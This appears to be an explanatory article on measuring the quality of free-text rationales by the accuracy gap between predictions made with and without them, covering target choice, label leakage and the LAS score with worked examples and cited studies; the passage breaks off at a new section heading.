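# Scoring Rationales by the Accuracy Gap Between Predictions Made With and Without Them

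## What does the accuracy gap measure?

A rationale is a free-text explanation for an answer, written by a person or generated by a language model. Researchers commonly measure how useful rationales are by having a person or a model answer a set of questions with them and again without them. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions. Papers also call it a simulatability score, a rationale quality score or a simulatability gain. The gap is easy to compute, but it is harder to decide what the predictor should see in each condition and who should do the predicting.

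### One question, taken apart

CoS-E is a dataset of everyday multiple-choice questions with human-written rationales. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) reproduces a question from it about what people are trying to do while they eat a hamburger with friends. The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

The input is the question and its options. The task model is the model whose answer needs explaining; suppose it picks "have fun". The rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". The predictor, which many papers call a simulator, is the person or model that reads the question, with or without the rationale, and picks an option. The target is the answer the predictor must match, which can be either the task model's answer or the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct. Here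 both are "have fun", and the choice between them matters only when the task model answers incorrectly.

Say the predictor picks "tasty" from the question alone and "have fun" once it has read the rationale. On this item the rationale helped. Over many items the score is

accuracy gap = Acc(with rationale) − Acc(without rationale)

where Acc is the share of items on which the predictor hits the target. The result can be negative. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) reports a predictor that scored 57.0 percent from the questions alone and 43.9 percent when it also read generated rationales, a gap of −13.1 points.

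### Where the idea came from

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a sense that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of test instead. Some need domain experts doing their real work, some need only lay people doing a simplified task, and some use no people, only a formal proxy such as a model's sparsity. In one of the simplified tasks, forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

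That definition doesn't account for how well the person would have done without the explanation. Someone who predicts 90 percent of a model's outputs with explanations might have predicted 88 percent from the inputs alone, since many outputs are easy to guess. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, added this comparison. They had 32 trained undergraduates predict a classifier's outputs, showed them explanations of how the classifier had treated other examples, and then had them predict again. By their account, no earlier evaluation had included a baseline of unexplained examples. They used "explanation" in the wider sense, which includes highlighted words and lists of influential features. In the same year, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured the same accuracy gap for free-text explanations, with a language model making the predictions.

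They were also reacting against the way most papers scored generated explanations, by their similarity to a human-written explanation for the same item. The usual tool was BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts share. *WT5?!* (2020), which trained a text-generating model to explain its own predictions, used BLEU on the CoS-E dataset but warned that the scores should be treated with caution because some of the human explanations were nonsense. One CoS-E item asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the human explanation is "health complications".

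Comparing rationales with reference texts would be flawed even if the references were clean, because a question usually has many valid rationales, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, and a comparison with one of them penalises the rest. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents e-SNLI, a set of about 570,000 human explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. It likewise judges BLEU unsuitable and leaves automatic scoring as an open question. Some researchers moved to better similarity scores. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) adds BLEURT, a learned score, based on earlier evidence that it tracks human ratings distinctly better than BLEU does.

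Even a better similarity score compares the wrong things if the purpose is to explain a model. Hase and colleagues describe a question whose correct answer is A and a task model that answers B. The human reference text supports A, so a generated explanation gets a higher BLEU score if it also supports A, even though it should explain why the model chose B. Their measurements on e-SNLI support this concern. Four ways of generating rationales had almost identical BLEU scores, between 19.4 and 20.9, but their scores on a version of the accuracy gap that controls for rationales that give away the answer ranged from −15.8 to +6.7.

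### Two hundred items

A predictor might answer 140 of 200 questions correctly without rationales. If, with rationales, it corrects 26 of its errors but gets 10 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, its total rises to 156.

| | Right with rationale | Wrong with rationale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Wrong without | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

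Accuracy rises from 70 to 78 percent, so the gap is 8 points. Hase and colleagues also score each item +1 if the rationale turns a wrong prediction right, −1 if it turns a right one wrong, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the mean of these scores, here (26 − 10)/200. The mean alone doesn't show that the rationales made 10 correct predictions wrong.

Rationales that turn a correct prediction wrong are easy to find in real data. In one CoS-E question about when people buy more products, the correct answer is "economic boom", but the human annotator's explanation was "being able to use", copied from one of the wrong options. The predictor answered correctly without this explanation and incorrectly with it. Another rationale, about runners who push too hard and end up exhausted, turned a wrong prediction right. These two changes cancel out in the accuracy gap because it averages over all items.

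Rationales that helped 16 items and harmed none would produce the same 8-point gap as rationales that helped 60 and harmed 44. A teacher choosing explanations for pupils would hardly treat the two sets as equivalent, but readers cannot tell them apart when a paper reports only the two accuracies.

The table also matters for the error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for two ways of computing them. If the conditions are independent samples, each accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The standard errors are then 3.2 points without rationales, 2.9 with them, and 4.4 for the gap. The 95 percent interval for the gap is about 8 ± 8.6 points (1.96 × 4.4), which includes zero.

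But the calculation suits an experiment in which the predictor answers one batch of 200 questions without rationales and a different batch with them. An easier second batch could then produce a gap by luck. In the example the questions are the same, and the right procedure is to take the 200 item scores and compute the standard error of their mean:

standard error = √(variance of the item scores / n) = √(0.174/200) ≈ 2.95 points

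Pairing shrinks the interval to about 8 ± 5.8 points, or roughly 2 to 14, so it no longer includes zero. Pairing helps because a question that is easy without a rationale tends to stay easy with one, so most items have a difference of 0 and add little noise. It helps less as more answers flip. The paired interval would be ± 3.8 points with 16 items helped and none harmed, but ± 9.9 with 60 helped and 44 harmed, which is wider than the unpaired interval.

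Some of the 36 flips in the example may have nothing to do with the rationales. A language model that samples its output can pick "tasty" on one run and "have fun" on the next, given the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the sampling of questions, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons between language models. Averaging several answers per question reduces prediction noise. On a coding test of 164 questions, two models near 50 percent accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, by 8 in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 in a paired one with averaging. A simple check for rationales is to run the condition without them twice and count how many answers change. If ten right answers become wrong between the two runs, prediction noise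 alone could account for the ten "harmed" items.

Studies with human predictors have small samples and wide confidence intervals. Hase and Bansal report ten changes in accuracy, one for each of five explanation methods on two types of data. The 95 percent confidence intervals range from ± 8.6 to ± 13.3 points, and only one change, a gain of 11.3 points, is larger than its margin of error.

### What the subtraction assumes

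The 8 points measure the effect of the rationales only if nothing else differs between the two conditions. People who predict first without explanations and later with them have also had practice in between. When the predictor is a trained model, researchers often train one network on questions alone and another on questions with rationales, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did, so the networks differ too. Hase and colleagues used a single network and hid either the question or the rationale at random during training. They found that without this step, the network relied too heavily on explanations and did worse on questions alone than a network trained on questions alone. Such a weak baseline would widen the gap even if the rationales were no better.

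Rationales also tend to come with an answer. If the predictor sees the task model's answer in only one condition, the gap mixes the value of the reasoning with the value of knowing the answer. To separate the two, the rationale's gain can be measured against an answer-only condition, in which the predictor sees the task model's answer but not its rationale. This baseline makes sense when the predictor must find the correct answer or predict how the task model will respond to a changed version of the question. It is pointless when the target is the task model's answer to the same question, because it gives the predictor the target. A rationale can also reveal the target by itself, a problem known as label leakage.

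*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the accuracy gap to changed questions and shows that the result depends heavily on what the baseline includes. Its predictors normally see the original question and the task model's answer both with and without the explanation. In that comparison, the explanations of Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family, added the least. When the researchers removed the original question and answer from the baseline, the same model showed the largest gain in the family. It picks the same class almost every time, so a predictor learns a lot from one of its answers, regardless of the explanation's content.

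The gap also depends on whether the predictor can use the rationales. A gap of zero may mean that the rationales are empty, that the predictor doesn't use them, or that it already had the information in them. Negative gaps are just as ambiguous. In the experiments of Wiegreffe and colleagues on a later version of CoS-E, human-written rationales raised a predictor's accuracy by 19.1 points, and rationales generated from the question alone lowered it by 12.8 points. The generated rationales may well have been worse, but the predictor had also been trained on human-written ones, and the gap doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the drop.

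Finally, the items have to represent the cases of interest. Miller's formulas treat the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and the ± 5.8 in the example holds only under that assumption. Several questions about one passage are not independent draws, and in one reading test Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Researchers sometimes depart from the natural mix on purpose. Hase and Bansal balanced their items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label. This is a sharper test of whether people follow the model, but the average no longer describes ordinary use, where a good model is usually right.

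The gap is an average effect for one predictor on one set of items. Mayne and colleagues gave the same explanations to five language models. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points for the predictor with the lowest baseline (65.0 percent) and by 4.8 points for the one with the highest (79.4 percent), which had less room to improve. Some papers divide the gap by the room for improvement for this reason. Scores for human-written rationales also changed when Hase and colleagues changed the predictor. On e-SNLI, the leakage-controlled score for the same rationales fell from 4.3 ± 2.0 with one pretrained model to −1.1 ± 2.7 with another. A claim that a rationale is worth a certain number of points is therefore incomplete without the predictor and the items.

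### Usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on the distinction because many papers blurred it. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning, a situation in which a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to have.

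Usefulness to a predictor is yet another property. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that marks the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's decision. It marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the markings than without them, because sensible-looking markings accompany correct outputs. The markings are useful even though none of them truly explains how the model decided. Conversely, a complete record of a neural network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would not help a person guess the next answer.

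Mayne and colleagues nevertheless base a test of faithfulness on prediction. They argue that a faithful explanation should reveal the model's criteria and so help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is reasonable if the observer can use the explanation and does not already know the criteria. But an explanation that helps prediction is not necessarily faithful, and they acknowledge that any plausible explanation, whatever its source, might help by supplying context. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. *FRAME* (2022) argues that scores comparing predictions with and without the rationale cannot fully capture faithfulness or plausibility.

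Plausibility, by definition, does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists persuasion, teaching and assigning blame among the purposes of human explanations, and a prediction test covers few of these purposes. Hase and Bansal found no sign that users' ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate rationales from 1 to 5. Among CoS-E rationales that revealed the answer, the mean rating was 2.58 where the rationale had corrected the predictor's answer, 2.65 where it had changed nothing, and 2.39 where it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. These differences were well within the margins of error.

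## Should the rationale help predict the model's answer or the correct one?

In the hamburger question, the task model's answer and the gold label were both "have fun". Suppose instead that the task model picks "indigestion" and gives the rationale "Greasy food often upsets people's stomachs". A predictor that would have chosen "have fun" from the question alone switches to "indigestion" when given this rationale. The switch makes the prediction correct and scores +1 if the target is the task model's answer, but makes it incorrect and scores −1 if the target is the gold label.

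The accuracy gap measures simulatability when the target is the task model's answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. If the target is the gold label instead, the gap measures how much the rationale helps with the task itself. We can call the first the "simulatability gap" and the second the "gold-label gap".

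### How far the two scores can diverge

The two scores differ only on items that the task model gets wrong, where a switch by the predictor can score in six ways:

| Without rationale | With rationale | Simulatability | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Model's answer | +1 | −1 |
| Another option | Model's answer | +1 | 0 |
| Another option | Correct answer | 0 | +1 |
| Correct answer | Another option | 0 | −1 |
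| Model's answer | Another option | −1 | 0 |
| Model's answer | Correct answer | −1 | +1 |

Over a whole dataset,

simulatability gap − gold-label gap = e × d

where e is the task model's error rate and d is the average difference between the two scores on the items it gets wrong. Since d lies between −2 and +2, the gaps can differ by at most 2e. A model that is wrong on 5 percent of items limits the difference to 10 points, but one that is wrong on 40 percent allows up to 80.

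Suppose the rationales always support the task model's answer. When the model is right, they add a net 10 hits per 100 items. When it is wrong, they move the predictor from the correct answer to the model's answer half the time and otherwise change nothing.

| Task model's error rate | Simulatability gap | Gold-label gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10 | +10 |
| 10% | +14 | +4 |
| 40% | +26 | −14 |

The rationales are equally persuasive in all three rows. As the task model makes more errors, the simulatability gap rises and the gold-label gap falls. The gold-label gap turns negative once the model is wrong on more than one item in six.

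When a question has only two options and the model picks the wrong one, every prediction matches either the model's answer or the correct one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered difficult two-option questions after seeing a language model's answer without explanations or sources. When the model was right, they agreed with it, and so were right themselves, 67.2 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they agreed with it 78.2 percent of the time and were right the other 21.8 percent. They agreed more with wrong answers partly because the researchers had selected questions that most people get wrong.

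### A score based on gold labels

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith use the gold label. Their rationale quality score, which later papers shorten to RQ, is simply the gold-label gap.

Wiegreffe and colleagues had a practical reason for using the gold label. They wanted to know whether a model's answers and rationales break down together, as they should if the two are closely linked inside the model, so they added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's numerical representation of the input. Up to a noise variance of 15, the model still answered "have fun" to the hamburger question and gave a rationale that fitted. At 20 it gave no usable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Even when there was no model answer to predict, they could still score the predictor against the gold label, which the noise doesn't change.

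One author also scored some items by hand and agreed with the automatic score on 82.5 percent of them. The paper describes the sample as 60 instances from both e-SNLI and CoS-E v1.11, the later version of CoS-E. This probably means 60 from each, since 82.5 percent of 60 is not a whole number. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because most items score 0. The published accuracies imply that at least 89 percent of e-SNLI items with human-written rationales score 0, so an annotator who marked every such item "no change" would agree with the metric at least that often.

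The researchers scored rationales from three sources, including a joint model, which writes an answer and then a rationale, and a question-only model, which writes a rationale before any answer exists.

| Source of rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +7.77 | +21.26 | +19.09 |
| Joint model | −0.86 | −6.21 | −6.06 |
| Question-only model | −1.63 | −12.11 | −12.77 |

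All the models were versions of T5-Base, a text-generating model with 220 million parameters. The figures are of historical interest and don't show how well current models explain their answers.

### What a negative score shows

The joint model's rationales made this predictor less accurate on this task, but they could still have accurately described how the joint model reached its answers.

In an appendix on the change of target, Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that RQ can be low either because the rationales are poor or because the model is often wrong and writes rationales that support its wrong answers. They note that RQ cannot distinguish between these causes, and they leave it to future work to develop a score that can.

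Their published accuracies suggest that the second cause matters a good deal. If a predictor always adopted the answer that the rationale supports, and the rationale always supported the joint model's answer, the predictor would be exactly as accurate as the joint model. Adding RQ to the predictor's accuracy without rationales shows how close it came:

| Accuracy on gold labels (%) | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
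|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor, question only | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |
| Predictor with joint model's rationales | 90.09 | 62.95 | 55.69 |
| Joint model's own answers | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |

On CoS-E v1.11, a predictor that always gave the joint model's answer would have had an RQ of −6.14, close to the measured score of −6.06. Rationales could therefore fit the model's answers perfectly, and have excellent simulatability, while scoring about −6 on gold labels. The similar scores don't prove that the predictor followed the rationales item by item, since different sets of errors can produce the same average.

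The comparison with human-written rationales is also uneven. The human annotators were explaining the gold label, so the answer they explained was always the correct one. The joint model was wrong on 35 percent of CoS-E v1.0. The 27-point difference between their scores is therefore partly due to model rationales that support wrong answers, along with any difference in writing quality and the effect of training the predictor on human-written text.

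Wiegreffe and colleagues conclude from the lower two rows of their results that rationales generated together with an answer are higher in quality than those generated from the question alone. Here too, correctness may explain much of the difference. They trained a separate network to choose an answer from the rationale and the answer options, without the question. On CoS-E v1.0, it chose the gold label for 62.0 percent of the joint model's rationales and 53.5 percent of the question-only model's. The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct answer more often, which raises RQ whether or not they explain anything better. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) shows that RQ gives high scores even to vacuous rationales that merely combine the question with the correct answer.

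A score closer to zero also doesn't always mean better rationales. In the noise experiment on CoS-E, RQ fell to its lowest point at a variance of 20 and then rose again, although the text kept getting worse. At 30, the output for the hamburger question repeated the wrong option "indigestion", and at 35 it was little more than stray punctuation. Wiegreffe and colleagues expect the predictor to ignore such text and rely on the question instead, which would bring the score back towards zero.

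### Does using the model's answer solve this?

The simulatability gap doesn't penalise a rationale for supporting a wrong answer. According to the appendix, many consider its minimum to be zero, assuming that a rationale that fits the model's answer should not make that answer harder to predict. A negative gap would then suggest that the rationale doesn't fit the answer.

The leakage-controlled score of Hase and colleagues does fall below zero in practice. The lowest results for a standard training method were −15.8 on e-SNLI and −7.1 on CoS-E, both from a model that wrote its explanations without taking its own answer into account. The scores were negative because explanations that did not give the answer away tended to mislead the predictor. A negative score here is stronger evidence of a fault in the explanations than a negative RQ is, although a predictor can also misread an explanation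 that fits.

But changing the target does not make the score independent of the task model's accuracy. *FRAME* tests this by using the task model's answer as the rationale. This rationale reveals the answer equally well whether the model is right or wrong, so a good metric should give it roughly the same score in both cases. With pretrained predictors trained to predict the task model's answers, scores for items the model answered correctly and incorrectly differed by 33 points on e-SNLI and by 23 and 25 points on the two versions of CoS-E. Predictors trained on gold labels but scored against the model's answers did little better, with differences of 20 to 28 points.

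A likely reason is that a predictor that can do the task can guess many of the model's correct answers without the rationale, but few of its mistakes, so the rationale has more to add where the model is wrong. *FRAME* treats this dependence as a defect. That is fair if the score is meant to describe the rationale alone, but the accuracy gap measures what the rationale adds to what the predictor can predict without it, and an unexpected answer leaves more to add. Either way, two models with different error rates can have different simulatability gaps even if their rationales are equally informative. Reporting the gap separately for items the model gets right and wrong would show this effect and how much of a low gold-label gap comes from the model's mistakes.

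### What each target can support

If a model labels two sentences a contradiction whenever the second contains the word "not", the rationale "the second sentence contains 'not'" is completely faithful. An observer could use it to predict the model's answers, but anyone who used it to find the correct answers would repeat the model's mistakes. A developer looking for faults needs this rationale, yet an accuracy gap measured against gold labels would penalise it on every item where the rule fails.

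In the reverse case, a model guesses correctly and attaches a sound textbook explanation. The explanation helps a student solve the problem but contains nothing about how the model reached its answer. Human-written rationales in datasets are similar, because their writers weren't trying to explain a model's behavior. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* mentions 2023 work in which researchers argue that simulatability alone is inadequate for judging such explanations and add a measure of how much they improve a model's performance on the task.

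A "useful" rationale can be one that helps predict the model's answer or one that helps predict the correct answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the first meaning, measuring the usefulness of explanations by simulatability. Mayne and colleagues also use the model's answer as the target in their test of faithfulness. Neither choice of target supports a claim that explanations help people reach correct answers. Chen and colleagues note that their own metric can give a high score to a rationale for a wrong answer, so it cannot replace a measure of the model's accuracy.

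Experiments with people show that the choice of target can change which explanations look best. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether each plate exceeded a certain fat content. Some explanations showed similar plates, and others listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. Participants who predicted the AI's decision were right 64 percent of the time with either kind. Other participants judged the food themselves. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, they were right 63 percent of the time with similar plates and 48 percent with ingredient lists. Participants who predicted the AI's decision also knew the true fat content, and their task forced them to study the explanations. The researchers consider this forced attention the main reason for the discrepancy.

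Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested free-text explanations by asking high-school graduates whether a language model's answers to difficult science and maths problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong by design. One group saw only the answer, another also saw an argument for it, and a third saw arguments for and against.

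| | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Accepted overall (%) | Judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 53.8 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 60.4 |

The participants had already seen the model's answer, so they were deciding whether to accept it rather than predicting it, but the table shows the same divergence. One-sided arguments increased agreement with the model most, while two-sided arguments left agreement unchanged and led to the highest share of correct judgements. With 25 people and about 200 judgements per condition, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly ±10 points, so the ranking on correctness is tentative.

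The comparison also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because people who trust a near-perfect model are usually right, whatever explanation they see. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the model were wrong only 10 percent of the time, people would judge correctly about 71 percent of the time with one-sided arguments and 66 percent with two-sided ones. One-sided arguments would then score higher on both measures, even though people would still accept more of the model's mistakes with them.

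## What if the rationale gives the answer away?

The rationale in the hamburger question was "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time". Someone who never saw the question could read this and still pick "have fun" over "tasty" and "indigestion". This is called label leakage. The rationale gives away the answer, so the predictor can get it right without any reasoning about the input. A large accuracy gap may then show only that the predictor can match a phrase to an option.

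A rationale can leak the answer even if it is false. In one CoS-E question, a man finds his old water hose near his car, and the options for where he found it include "garage". A model's rationale was "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". This is false, but it changed a wrong prediction to a right one, so it scored +1.

### Why leakage is hard to condemn

Hase and colleagues test for leakage by giving the predictor the rationale without the question. If the predictor still picks the target, the rationale counts as leaking. By this test, human-written rationales leak in about 85 percent of CoS-E items and 97 percent of e-SNLI items. These figures include some lucky guesses, since both tasks have three options. If the predictor guessed at random whenever a rationale didn't leak, the true shares would be about 78 and 96 percent.

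The e-SNLI figure is so high partly because the wording of a rationale often reveals the label. In that dataset, the predictor must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) points out that "A is a B" usually goes with entailment and "A is not a B" with contradiction. "You can not infer they are at church" signals the neutral label even to a reader who hasn't seen the two sentences.

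Many rationales that give the label away are still good. One e-SNLI item pairs a sentence about a girl running with a sentence about a boy running into a wall, and the rationale is "A girl is not a boy". This fully explains the contradiction, and it also gives the label away. A good argument often makes its conclusion obvious, and Hase and colleagues say explicitly that they don't regard leakage as a defect. Deleting the answer's words from the rationale wouldn't help much, because "a good time" still reveals the answer "have fun".

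### Building a leakage-adjusted score

Hase and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which three things affect whether the predictor is right: the input, the content of the rationale, and whether the rationale leaks the answer. They want to isolate the effect of the content. To control for the input, they subtract the predictor's accuracy without the rationale from its accuracy with it, which gives the ordinary accuracy gap. To control for leakage, they use a standard method from causal inference and compare only cases with the same leakage status.

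The predictor therefore answers each item three times. Let b be 1 if it hits the target with both question and rationale, q be 1 if it does so with the question alone, and r be 1 if it does so with the rationale alone. Each is 0 otherwise. The value of r sorts the items into two groups, and the score, leakage-adjusted simulatability or LAS, is the plain average of the two gaps:

LAS₁ = mean of (b − q) over the leaking items, where r = 1

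LAS₀ = mean of (b − q) over the non-leaking items, where r = 0

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 900 of 1,000 rationales leak.

| Group | Items | Net change in correct predictions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | +90 | +10 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | −10 | −10 |
| All | 1,000 | +80 | +8 |

The raw gap for these 1,000 items is +8, but LAS is (10 − 10)/2 = 0. LAS equals the raw gap we would get if exactly half of the rationales leaked and each group kept its own gap. Hase and colleagues weight the groups equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate.

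One network, a T5-Base model trained on the task model's answers, makes all three predictions, so the researchers sometimes hid the question or the rationale during its training. On e-SNLI, they gave a weight of 0.4 to predictions from both texts, 0.4 to those from the question alone and 0.2 to those from the rationale alone. On CoS-E, the weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They chose these weights by checking accuracy, but the leakage test on CoS-E therefore relies on predictions from the rationale alone, which the network was never trained to make. If it makes them badly, leaking rationales end up in the non-leaking group.

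### What the scores showed

Hase and colleagues scored human-written rationales and those from four kinds of model, whose names combine two design choices. In a multi-task (MT) model, one network learns both to answer and to write rationales. In a serial-task (ST) model, one network writes the rationales and another reads them to answer. A reasoning (RE) model writes its rationale from the input alone, while a rationalising (RA) model also uses an answer. ST-RA writes a rationale for every option, and its second network scores each option together with the rationale written for it.

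The table gives LAS with 95 percent intervals, and the predictor's accuracy when it saw both the input and the rationale.

| Source of rationales | LAS, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, e-SNLI (%) | Accuracy, CoS-E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 98.36 | 90.11 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 99.84 | 88.53 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 93.87 | 82.21 |
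| MT-RA | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 99.97 | 92.31 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 93.72 | 81.05 |

The researchers conclude that ST-RA's rationales score about as well as human ones. ST-RA scores higher on e-SNLI and lower on CoS-E, but the intervals are wide enough that chance could explain either difference. The researchers also stress that a similar score means only a similar effect on the predictor, so ST-RA's rationales may not be as good as human ones in every respect. The rationalising models did better than their reasoning counterparts on both datasets.

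A small group of non-leaking rationales can make LAS strongly negative even when the predictor is usually right. For MT-RE on e-SNLI, the predictor was right 93.72 percent of the time, but LAS was −15.83. Suppose that 5 percent of the rationales don't leak and that they cut accuracy on their items from 85 to 50 percent, while the rest raise it from 93 to 96 percent. Overall accuracy with rationales is then 93.7 percent, the raw gap is about +1, and LAS is (−35 + 3)/2 = −16. The numbers in this example are invented, but they fit the earlier finding that MT-RE's non-leaking rationales tended to mislead the predictor.

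The intervals account for the choice of test items but not for randomness in training. When Hase and colleagues retrained all the models with two other random seeds, MT-RE's score on e-SNLI was −5.55 and −4.66, far outside the interval around the original −15.83. Human-written rationales on CoS-E varied much less, scoring 14.73, 15.46 and 16.16 across the three seeds. The order of the sources stayed mostly the same, so the rankings are more reliable than the individual scores.

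### Training a model to raise the score

If LAS measures something worth having, a model could learn to write rationales that score well on it. Hase and colleagues tried this by training an MT model and a predictor together. The model's rationales earned a reward that rose with the probability the predictor gave to the model's answer after reading both texts, and fell with the probability it gave after reading the rationale alone:

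reward = α · p(answer | input, rationale) − (1 − α) · p(answer | rationale)

The second term discourages the model from simply stating its answer. The weight α was 0.8 on CoS-E. This version is for reinforcement learning. The other version uses logarithms of the probabilities and replaces the choice of each word with a smooth approximation, which allows training by ordinary gradient descent.

With gradient descent, the share of leaking rationales from MT-RA on CoS-E fell from 85.58 to 75.21 percent, and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08, though the rise was not statistically significant. Only one of the four changes in LAS under this method was significant, an improvement from −15.83 to −10.08 for MT-RE on e-SNLI. Even this may have little to do with the new objective, since retraining the same model with a different seed and without the objective had raised the score more. Reinforcement learning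 was unstable and lowered MT-RA's score on CoS-E to −9.15.

### Do people agree with the score?

Three of the researchers did the predictor's task themselves on 600 items, with rationales from people and from ST-RA. For each item, they made one prediction from the input, one from the rationale and one from both, and none of them saw the same item twice. They compared their results with T5's.

The rank correlation between T5's leakage judgments and the researchers' was 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In most of the disagreements, T5 missed a leak. Of the 214 rationales it classed as non-leaking, the researchers found that 87, or 41 percent, gave the answer away. The share could differ in a full dataset, because the sample was roughly balanced across T5's categories, but the non-leaking group determines half of LAS. T5 also made the opposite error. It classed the human-written rationale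 "kosher restaurant is not in new york city" as leaking when the answer was "new york city", presumably because the rationale contains the right option, even though it is an argument against that option.

The researchers and T5 agreed less on the item scores of −1, 0 and +1, with a rank correlation of 0.29. Of the rationales that scored +1 with T5, 31 percent also scored +1 with the researchers and 65 percent scored 0, often because the researchers could already answer from the question. Rationales that scored −1 with T5 usually scored 0 with the researchers, who were not misled by the rationales that had led T5 to a wrong prediction. LAS would therefore tend to be closer to zero with human predictors. The researchers were also better than T5 at predicting people's answers and worse at predicting the model's, with an average difference of 12.83 points.

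The second check found that the crowd ratings described earlier were related to leakage but not to item-level LAS. In a regression, workers' ratings were 0.21 points higher on CoS-E and 0.27 points higher on e-SNLI when a rationale gave away the answer by itself. The instructions had told workers to give low ratings to rationales that only repeated the answer, so workers were probably not rewarding bare repetition. More likely, the ratings were higher because people like clear arguments, and rationales that argue clearly for an answer tend to leak it.

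Wiegreffe and colleagues later summarised these checks as showing "moderate to high correlation" with human scores in both the expert and the crowdsourced setting. This overstates the evidence for LAS itself, because the expert check supports the leakage test better than the item scores, and the crowd ratings support the predictor's accuracy rather than its improvement.

### A few items can decide the score

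Researchers have continued to use or recommend LAS. *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?* (2024) applies it to the reasoning of prompted language models, and *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, after finding negative raw gaps, suggests that LAS might be a better metric. A drawback of weighting the leaking and non-leaking groups equally is that, if a share p of the rationales leak, each non-leaking item counts p/(1 − p) times as much as a leaking one. This ratio is about 6 at 85 percent leakage and about 32 at 97 percent.

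The e-SNLI test set has 9,824 items. With 97 percent leakage, only about 295 items are non-leaking, yet they determine half the score. Changing one prediction in this group moves LAS by 0.17 points, compared with 0.005 in the leaking group. On the e-SNLI development set, MT-RA scored 2.70 ± 8.59, and Hase and colleagues note that intervals widen when the non-leaking group is very small.

If every rationale leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection and adds that if all but one leak trivially, the score will be high, which is unintended. In fact, the score could be high or low, depending on the one rationale that doesn't leak. Suppose 999 rationales state the answer and raise accuracy from 70 to 100 percent. The gap is +30 in the leaking group and +100, 0 or −100 in the other. LAS, the average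 of the two gaps, is then 65, 15 or −35. Pruthi and colleagues avoid the problem by withholding explanations at test time.

### Stating the answer still pays

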